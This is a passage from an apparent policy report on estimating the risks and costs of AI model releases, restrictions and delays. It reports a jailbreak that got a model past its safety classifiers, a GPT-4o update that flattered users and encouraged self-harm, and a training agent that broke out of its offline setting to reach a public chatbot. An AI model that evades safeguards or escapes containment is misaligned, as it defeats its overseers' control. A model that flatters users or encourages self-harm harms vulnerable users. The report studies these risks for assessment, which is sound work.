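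After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An interval that wide matters when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose that, without LLMs, one such attack every thousand years would kill a million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If the ratio for a laboratory task applied to whole attacks, the central estimate would be 400 more deaths a year, with an interval from 260 fewer to 1,620 more. The ratio may not apply to whole attacks, however, because real attackers must also obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the trial left out both.

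The trial is still good evidence against the claim that LLMs of that period turned beginners into competent virologists. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that LLMs would more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no such increase. The researchers also made the test more demanding by using models without safety classifiers, the smaller automated systems that block requests classified as dangerous. In that respect, the LLM group resembled people using open weights more than customers of a hosted service.

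The trial is weaker evidence about models released since. Participants had access to the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation of models, and to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol was released ten months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models now make far fewer errors in DNA sequences, and those errors were one of the obstacles participants met. They advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Users may also get better at working with the models, since 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image of their work for the model to examine.

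According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even with extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic was describing a risk from states that it couldn't exclude, so its statement doesn't contradict the trial. But an assessor looking at a 2026 model should treat 1.4 as a historical figure and give more weight to the upper half of the interval until somebody repeats the experiment.

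### Harm on record after release

For some kinds of misuse, assessors have records of actual harm. The clearest case involving open weights is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues assessed this using the same six steps they applied to flaw-finding and reached the opposite conclusion, that open models had already added considerable risk.

People had used Photoshop for this abuse for years before open image models existed, and users of one automated service on Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open image models made it easier to retrain a model to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill could use the retrained version once someone shared it. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with identifiable victims.

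Defence is also much harder than for software flaws. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and no equivalent of a software patch can protect victims. Platforms can remove the images and the models tailored to produce them, but offenders can move to encrypted or anonymous channels. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

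An exact estimate of the added harm would require knowing how many images the same offenders would have made with Photoshop, but these records show only which tools they choose. The main argument that the harm grew is that the new tools let people without skills make such images, and that argument is strong.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model that proves harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind many ChatGPT conversations. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The cause was a fault in the model, not misuse, but a developer that discovers misuse can also withdraw the model, or close only the accounts responsible. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the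 company could not have recalled whatever evaluators had found.

A host can also watch for patterns of abuse and trace them to particular users, though it may not be able to tell a maintainer's request from an attacker's, and it sees little of what its customers build with the answers. The developer of an open-weight model has only indirect evidence. It can study the modified versions that people post, including thousands of text models that users have retrained to disable safeguards, and it can look at abuse of similar hosted models and guess that its own model is being abused in the same ways. It can also mark the model's output so that others can recognise it, but users can remove the marks.

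This difference in visibility distorts any comparison based on recorded incidents. Suppose criminals misuse a hosted model 100 times and an open one 300 times. If the host detects 40% of the misuse of its model and investigators trace 5% of the misuse of the open one, the records will contain 40 incidents for the hosted model and 15 for the open one. An assessor who trusted those counts would wrongly conclude that the hosted model was more dangerous.

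The absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is slight evidence that existing open models don't make catastrophes easy, because people would notice a catastrophe even if they couldn't trace it to a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in warning that this absence is not evidence of safety. Still, the absence provides almost no evidence about less visible harms such as fraud, or about the next, more capable model.

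### What it costs to give up the power to withdraw

The GPT-4o case suggests a way to quantify irreversibility. The value of being able to withdraw a model is the harm that withdrawal would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the developer will discover a reason to withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that value, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw-finding model proves far more useful to criminals than the tests suggested and causes 20 extra clinic closures a month. If the developer hosts the model, it notices the problem after a month and withdraws the model, so 20 clinics close. If the developer has published the weights, criminals use their copies for two years and 480 clinics close. Withdrawal would have prevented 460 closures, so being unable to withdraw the model adds 46 expected closures (10% of 460).

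The figure is smaller if criminals can switch to another model. If 60% of them would move to an equally good rival after a withdrawal, the withdrawal would prevent only 40% of the 460 closures, and the figure falls to about 18. It falls to zero if the developer would never notice the problem, or would notice it but keep the service running for commercial reasons. A company that claims credit for being able to withdraw its model should therefore be able to say what would make it do so and who is monitoring for the signs.

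The assessor has to count these closures only once. If the estimate for open weights already covers the bad case over the full two years, it includes the harm added by irreversibility, and the hosted option should have a lower figure. An assessor who works from a single best guess about the model will miss this harm, because it depends on what the developer might learn later.

Open weights also make mistakes harder to correct. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but businesses that built products on the old one may never install it. Users can also create new flaws accidentally, since retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards.

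In practice, a release can be partly reversed. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined people will find another copy. The lack of a full recall also helps scientists who want to repeat an experiment, because they need the same model to remain available. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies undermine such research by regularly retiring models they host.

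A developer can reduce the harm by learning what it can about a model before giving up control of it. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai, citing the danger of misuse, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first. The company then offered a hosted version more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company and its co-authors, and it includes no figures on what the stages revealed.

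Tse and colleagues also conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on monitoring or blocking accounts to contain a mistake. They don't say how much lower. The calculation above gives one way to decide, based on how likely the developer is to discover a problem after release and how much withdrawing the model would help.

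### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that a model, once public, becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next one. Each release can then seem to add little risk while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises annual clinic closures by no more than 5% over the current number. If there are 40 closures a year at the start and 20 successive releases each add 5%, the regulator allows every release and closures reach 106 a year.

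The same test result can look both reassuring and alarming. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with others on the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Other open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little compared with them. But the best models in the comparison were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts, so the general level was already high.

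The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the 2026 edition repeats the concern about open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that comparing each new model with existing ones could lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most strongly to developers comparing an open-weight release with their own previous one, because neither can be withdrawn.

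The bluntest critics want to drop the concept of marginal risk. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that institutions use it to justify risks that are unacceptable in themselves. An example adapted from the discussion of that post gives the objection some support. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would fall only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds just 3.2 percentage points.

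The example also shows why assessors need the concept of marginal risk. A developer deciding alone controls only those 3.2 points, so attributing the whole 99.2% to its decision would overstate what its restraint could achieve. But it is a mistake to treat a small marginal risk as a sign that the situation is acceptable.

One remedy is to keep a second baseline with a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The laboratory trial uses a baseline without modern AI, because it compares LLMs with the internet alone and not with last year's LLMs.

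In the clinic example, a regulator that compared every release with the original 40 closures, and allowed a rise of at most 50%, would stop the ninth release, which takes the total from 59 to 62. But refusing it would prevent only three closures a year, because criminals would keep the eight models they already have. An assessor therefore needs both the rise since the original date, to see how much harm has built up, and the rise since the previous release, to see how much a refusal would prevent. The comparison with the original date also becomes harder to make each year, as hospitals, criminals and software change for reasons unrelated to AI.

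The other remedy is to cap total risk. The 2025 edition of the safety report says that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. A cap works best for harms that people can count, such as closed clinics. Rare catastrophes have no annual count to compare with a limit. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept that, for this reason, total risk is harder to measure than added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers mostly set limits on model capabilities instead, which are easier to test but are only a proxy for harm.

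A cap also needs somebody to enforce it across companies. A developer can keep to its own cap while its rivals exceed it, and several companies' rules let them relax their safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues show that relaxing safeguards in this way can increase total harm even when the rival's model is equally capable. For example, harmful medical advice grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second such model with its own customers harms additional people.

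Open-weight models make a cap harder to maintain, because each one published uses up part of it permanently. A regulator can order some hosted models offline if they bring the total to the limit, but if open-weight models do, stopping further releases will at best keep the total from rising, and only better defences can lower it. Those defences take time to build, so a regulator that expects to reach the limit has to start work on them well before then.

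## Estimating the harm that restricted access causes

When a developer restricts a model that finds software flaws, programmers without access may get less done and learn less, and defenders may miss flaws that the model would have found. A safety classifier may block legitimate requests from people who do have access. Some users will move to a rival system with weaker safeguards, and those who stay will depend on whoever grants access. People who have grown attached to a system may also be distressed when it disappears.

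How much work people lose under a restriction depends on the next best tool they can use. Suppose a restriction excludes 1,000 volunteer maintainers for six months. Each would repair five flaws a month with the restricted model, four with a weaker open-weight model and two with no AI at all. The restriction then prevents one repair per maintainer per month, or 6,000 in total. If each maintainer also needs two weeks to set up the weaker model and works without AI in the meantime, the restriction prevents another 1,000 repairs. An assessor who compared the restricted model with no AI at all would estimate 18,000 lost repairs, more than twice the true figure of 7,000.

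### Three analyses of Italy's ChatGPT ban

These invented figures assume that the assessor knows how much people would do with and without the model. Economists could measure this difference when Italy banned ChatGPT, because the ban began suddenly and was unrelated to how well anyone's work was going. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy for four weeks.

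Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the ban. They later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more people and uses different measures. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for much longer in *Beyond Code* (2025). All three analyses use public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They subtract the change in other European countries from the change in Italy, which removes trends common to all the countries.

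| Analysis | Users | Period | Main measure | Result during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | About a week on either side of the start | Whether a user released a finished version of a program that day | About 50% less likely for two working days, only among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | Whether a user did any productive work on the site that day | No significant change overall; less experienced users did more |
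| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | 16 weeks, including all four of the ban | Weekly number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes | Down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

The 50% fall is the least secure of these results. Only about 2.4% of the users concerned make a release on a given day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in two groups of users over those two days, and of the eight results, only this one was statistically significant. Eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. These tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

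In the 2024 paper, less experienced users were about two percentage points more likely to be active on a given day, compared with a usual rate of 23%. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT had been a distraction. Experienced users produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported problems.

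Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whose output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The output of more experienced developers did not change significantly. Developers in Italy also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, which suggests that they learned less, although the evidence for this is weaker.

The difference in study length is the most obvious explanation for the disagreement, but it cannot fully explain it. A four-day study cannot detect slower learning or a project that stalls in its third week. However, Bonabi and colleagues' weekly results show that Italian output was already down 7.9% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

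The studies also measure activity differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure is whether a developer was active on a given day, so someone who goes from ten code changes a day to six has cut output by 40% but still counts as active. This may explain part of the gap, though they report broadly similar results when they count actions instead. They classify anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later, about half their sample, as inexperienced, while Bonabi and colleagues include only the newest quarter of users, who may have relied on ChatGPT more. The two studies also use different comparison countries. Running both methods on the same users would show which of these choices matters most.

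Workarounds complicate all three analyses. On the first working day of the ban, Italians searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of the harder-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper attributes the brief fall in releases to time spent finding such routes. The analyses count users who got round the ban as having lost ChatGPT, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect on people who went without it.

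Researchers disagree about whether Italians could use rival chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians had no official access to either at the time. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. They see no meaningful difference between these figures, but a smaller fall in the supported languages would be expected if a few developers had switched to Copilot.

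The 6.4% estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest sample and covers the whole ban. With its margin of error, it ranges from about 2% to 10%. But it measures activity, and a developer can make fewer code changes without producing less useful software.

The 6.4% figure does not apply directly to a restriction in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and developers used it by copying code in and out of a chat window. Many now give whole tasks to AI agents, so losing every AI tool would probably harm them more than the ban did. But developers also have many more substitutes now, so losing one model may harm them less.

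### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 left users without a leading model but with access to others nearly as good. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to senior US officials, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. This makes Amazon's concern more likely to have been sincere, but we can infer little from it about how dangerous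 the method was.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order and that the Commerce Department issued it. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

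The public account of the government's reasoning comes largely from Anthropic, the company it restricted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order cited national security without giving details, and that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on that concern. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and a method that defeated one safeguard might have defeated others. Officials could also lift a suspension later, whereas they could not undo an attack. But an order based on nationality was poorly suited to this danger, because its terms would have let an American criminal keep access.

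Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. After the order ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. It also reported that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reportedly do the same.

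If these tests are accurate, the findings in Amazon's report added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to gain from the result. The tests also show only that weaker models could match what Amazon found, and a more determined attacker using the same method might have found more. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that US government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were very strong.

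### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter argued that the reported method only let users review code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work, and that defenders needed AI to repair software before attackers could exploit it. It described models like Mythos as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". It also said Fable 5's protections had been so strict that they were "the source of humor in the cyber community on launch day" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

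The signatories know the field well, and some run companies whose customers need flaws found. But Stamos is chief product officer of Corridor, and other signatories lead firms that sell security products. Such firms may want access to the best models for commercial reasons. The signatories' support for Anthropic's account is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own word, but weaker than an independent test.

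Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, objected that the letter's statements contradicted each other. If several other models can do the same work, defenders lose little when one is suspended. The letter is most persuasive about the marginal risk of Fable 5, but the same evidence weakens its claim that the suspension left defenders worse off. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos in the first place.

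Stamos partly answers this objection. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the Mythos models, and not Fable 5, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully automated attack. He also said that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Such a precedent could do harm even if the suspension did very little, because developers might stop building tools that the government could shut off. An estimate that covers only the weeks of the suspension would miss that harm.

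The government ended the order in stages, letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return for the lifted controls, the company agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

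### What the suspension did to people's work

In the preprint *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured the effect on software developers. Hua followed 297 people who used Fable 5 during the three days before the order and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that remained available. The main outcome was the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days.

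Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate for proposed changes by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). This is compatible with no effect, or with the suspension losing users up to about four accepted changes per hundred proposed. Fable 5's users did not slow down during the suspension, when they proposed an average of 5.0 changes a day, compared with 4.8 before its launch and 5.2 after it returned.

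This is good evidence that the suspension did not badly disrupt everyday programming. Most of the affected developers moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. But about 93% of these developers' changes already became part of a project within a week, so a better model could not raise that share much. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, 95% of the changes had been accepted by the people who wrote them, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Three days is also too short for anyone to have come to rely on a model.

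Hua's results do not cover the defenders who lost Mythos 5, for whom substitutes were much scarcer. Some US organisations went without it for two weeks, and Anthropic was still trying to restore access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. These defenders may have been able to use an earlier version, Mythos Preview, because the order named only the two new models. An assessor could estimate their loss by asking each partner how many flaws it found and repaired in the weeks before, during and after the suspension. Without such figures, the letter's warning about weaker defence and the opposite claim both remain untested.

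The Italian and American results are compatible. Italy removed the leading chatbot when developers had few alternatives, and the largest study found a modest loss, mainly among beginners. The 2026 order removed the best of several good models, and any loss in ordinary coding was too small for Hua to detect.

### Where the users went

Substitutes reduce the harm to users but can create risks if their safeguards are weaker. Some evidence that users switch comes from OpenRouter, a service programmers use to send requests to models from many companies. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on the service's data, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. Over the same period, the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from 0% to 6.7%.

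The post credits the suspension with much of this change, but the evidence is weak. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before the launch, so about half the later fall was a return from a brief peak. The starting figure of 0% for GLM also conflicts with the post's own daily data, which imply a share of nearly 2% in early June. And OpenRouter users can switch models more easily than a company that has built its systems around one supplier.

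In Hua's data, by contrast, about 75% of the labelled changes by former Fable 5 users during the suspension carried the Opus 4.8 label. However, the labels identify only Anthropic's models, so they would not show developers who had switched to GLM.

An assessor should record which system people moved to as well as how many moved. Anthropic can still monitor somebody who switches to Opus 4.8, but not somebody who downloads GLM 5.2. The loss of monitoring makes little difference for most people, and it can be an advantage, as it was for the Hugging Face responders. But if even a few criminals switch to an unmonitored system, the developer of the restricted model loses its chance to detect them. If a restriction stops 50 criminals but sends 10 others to an unmonitored system, counting blocked accounts overstates the harm prevented.

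### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Restrictions also affect people who keep their access. Anthropic's safety classifiers for Fable 5 block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a working chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws that either a defender or an attacker could use. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

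A margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. A regulator makes a similar trade when it sets a stricter pass mark for reviewing models. One can picture the classifier as scoring each request for how dangerous it looks and blocking everything above a cut-off, with the margin lowering that cut-off. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the cut-off usually reaches only requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic believes this happened with the method Amazon reported.

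An invented example shows how many harmless requests a wider margin can block. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or 9,999. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or 49,995. The wide margin catches 9 more dangerous requests but blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, about 4,400 for each extra dangerous request.

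That is worthwhile if one in nine of the extra dangerous requests would have shut down a hospital, but not if the worst likely result was the discovery of a minor flaw that any public model could find. How much each interruption harms the user also depends on what they get instead. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so the user loses only the difference between the two models and perhaps some time.

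The false-positive rate in this example is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, either 1% or 5%. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of blocked requests that were harmless, which is over 99% in both cases because dangerous requests are so rare. A critic could quote the second figure to make even a very accurate classifier look useless.

Anthropic's account of the suspension does not include a false-positive rate. To end the dispute, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure how many harmless requests the classifier stops. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the order kept causing problems for users after it ended.

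The closest published figure comes from a benchmark of tasks that agents complete by typing commands to a computer. Hua reports that one in five of Fable 5's runs on it switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. The figure predates the new classifier, and it is not a false-positive rate for ordinary use, since the tasks are unusually hard and one run can involve many requests. A block rate that a person asking single questions would hardly notice can interrupt an agent's work often. If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a 22-step task has about a 20% chance of at least one block.

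Developers need to measure separately how often safeguards block legitimate biology requests. Fable 5 has safeguards in biology as well as coding, but a vaccine researcher's requests resemble dangerous ones in different ways from a programmer's, so a rate measured on code is a poor guide. A developer could ask biologists to label a random sample of real requests without seeing the classifier's decisions, then count how many of the legitimate ones the classifier had blocked. It should report the result separately for students, hospital laboratories and specialists in infectious disease, because most people never ask about viruses and an average over all users would therefore look small.

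### Depending on whoever grants access

Users can lose access without warning even if no classifier blocks them. Fable 5's customers did not cause its suspension and could not end it. Mythos 5's users needed approval from both Anthropic and the US government, and foreign partners had to wait longer than some American ones. In a defender-first release, the defenders that the developer selects depend on others' decisions in the same way.

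An assessor can estimate this harm by multiplying the chance of losing access by the cost of the interruption. Suppose a hospital supplier has a 10% chance each year of losing access to its model for three weeks, and that each interruption would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If keeping a second model ready would prevent three-quarters of the damage, it is worth up to $15,000 a year to the supplier. Even in years without an interruption, the supplier either carries the full risk or pays to reduce it.

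A second model is less useful if the same authority can restrict both. In June 2026, a supplier using Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from different developers, would still have depended on one government, because the Trump administration could restrict access to both. An open-weight model avoids this problem if the supplier has the hardware and staff to run it.

### Distress when a system disappears

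The loss can also be personal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, it restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of the protesters wrote about GPT-4o as a companion and were unmoved by the argument that its replacement was more capable.

These protests show that some people were distressed, but not how many, because users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. A developer could find out by surveying a random sample of users before it announces a withdrawal and again some weeks later. It would also need to survey similar users of a model it was keeping, since people's moods change for many other reasons.

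*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied a milder version of this experience by asking knowledge workers to go without LLMs for four days, keep a diary and then discuss it in interviews. The participants discovered gaps in how they worked and came to see the tools differently. Such a study can reveal what people miss, which helps an assessor write better survey questions. But it concerns work, and giving up a tool for four days is very different from losing a companion permanently.

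Withdrawing GPT-4o may also have protected some users, because people strongly attached to a model may be especially vulnerable to faults like those in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. The assessor should therefore record both the distress and the protection for this group. If the model is not causing urgent harm, the developer can reduce the distress by giving several months' notice and letting users save their conversations.

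## Estimating the harm and the benefit of delay

To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, an assessor has to estimate how much safer the later release would be and compare that with what people lose in the meantime.

A developer can use a delay to test the model and repair its faults. Meanwhile, software suppliers can fix flaws in their products, hospitals can improve their backups, and regulators can hire staff who understand the system. Giving some defenders early access to the model can speed up this work.

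For most users, a delay only postpones the benefits, but some losses may be permanent, as when a clinic closes during the delay and never reopens. If a developer waits six months to keep a capability from attackers, but a rival releases an equally capable model after two months, the delay holds attackers back for only those two months, and some of the developer's customers may have moved to a system with weaker safeguards. Waiting can also make the eventual change more abrupt, because people who could have adapted to three small improvements one at a time have to adapt to all three at once.

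### Delaying release, internal use or development

News reports use "pause" for several different decisions, which leave different dangers in place.

| What the developer delays | What can continue | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Staff use the model and train its successors | Accidents inside the company, theft of the weights, a growing lead over the public |
| Internal deployment | Researchers test the model in sealed-off environments | Theft, or escape during a test |
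| Development | People use existing models | Misuse of those models, progress by rivals |

OpenAI made two such decisions in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which delayed development and internal use. Its other decision was to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the incident.

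Delaying public release protects people only from misuse by outsiders, so it could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Working out how long to wait

Suppose a release could cause a loss of 4,000 units on some common scale of harm, and each month of delay causes a loss of 15 units by postponing benefits. Repairs cut the probability of the 4,000-unit loss by 1 percentage point in the first month, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third.

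| Month of delay | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the month | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 | 15 | +25 |
| Second | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

The developer should wait two months and then release the model, for a net gain of 30. A three-month delay is still better than immediate release, since it prevents 70 units of loss and causes 45. An assessor who compared only those two options would approve the third month, even though that month does more harm than good.

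The size of the possible loss is usually the least certain input, so the assessor can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify the delay. The third month is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds 6,000 units (15 divided by 0.0025). People may find it easier to agree on whether the loss exceeds that figure than on its size.

Judging each month separately works when progress slows steadily, but fails when a repair takes a long time to finish. Suppose three months of work cut the risk by 2 points, but only in the last month. The delay avoids 80 units of loss and causes 45, yet a developer looking only one month ahead would never start the work. The assessor should compare whole plans as well as single months. The assessor should also redo the figures if a rival releases a similar model, because the release will probably shrink both the loss that a delay can prevent and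 the benefits it postpones.

### When waiting can change the decision

The risk in that example fell because somebody fixed something. A delay that brings only information can also be worthwhile, provided the information could change what the developer does.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case releasing it brings 100 units of benefit, and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that would cause 500 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 40 (90 − 50). Waiting a month for a test subtracts 15 units. If the test always finds the fault and the developer then withholds the model, the expected value rises to 75 (90 − 15). If the developer would release the model whatever the result, waiting lowers the expected value to 25 (40 − 15).

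A weak test may not justify the wait either. Suppose it finds the fault only half the time and wrongly fails 20% of sound models. Acting on the result avoids 25 units of expected harm but loses 18 units of benefit. The net gain of 7 is less than the 15 units lost by waiting a month for the test. Before the test starts, the assessor should ask the developer which results would lead it to hold the model back. If none would, the test is not a reason for delay.

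Some faults appear only when many people use a system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing (expanding a technology's use and watching the effects) from learning by waiting (letting time pass at the same level of use). In their model, nobody can reverse an expansion. A firm that expands slowly can still stop at a low level of use if the news is bad, but it gives up some of the gains if the news is good.

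Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that may know more than its regulator and may ignore part of the harm to other people. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway, which makes its promises more credible.

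Their proof depends on expansion being irreversible, as it is for open weights. A developer that hosts its model can reduce access again, so it can rely more on learning by doing. For example, it might admit 1,000 users in the first month and 10,000 in the second if it has found no serious problem.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

Researchers have studied delay in other industries for longer than in AI. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the introduction of automated cars. Their permissive policy let people buy the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter policies made people wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. They compared 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how widely people adopted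 them and how the cars improved.

In nearly all conditions, introducing autonomous vehicles sooner would save more lives over 15 years than waiting, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Over 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Earlier introduction would also let the cars improve sooner. Testing them for longer before sale is a poor alternative, because the article reports that proving their safety on real roads would take decades.

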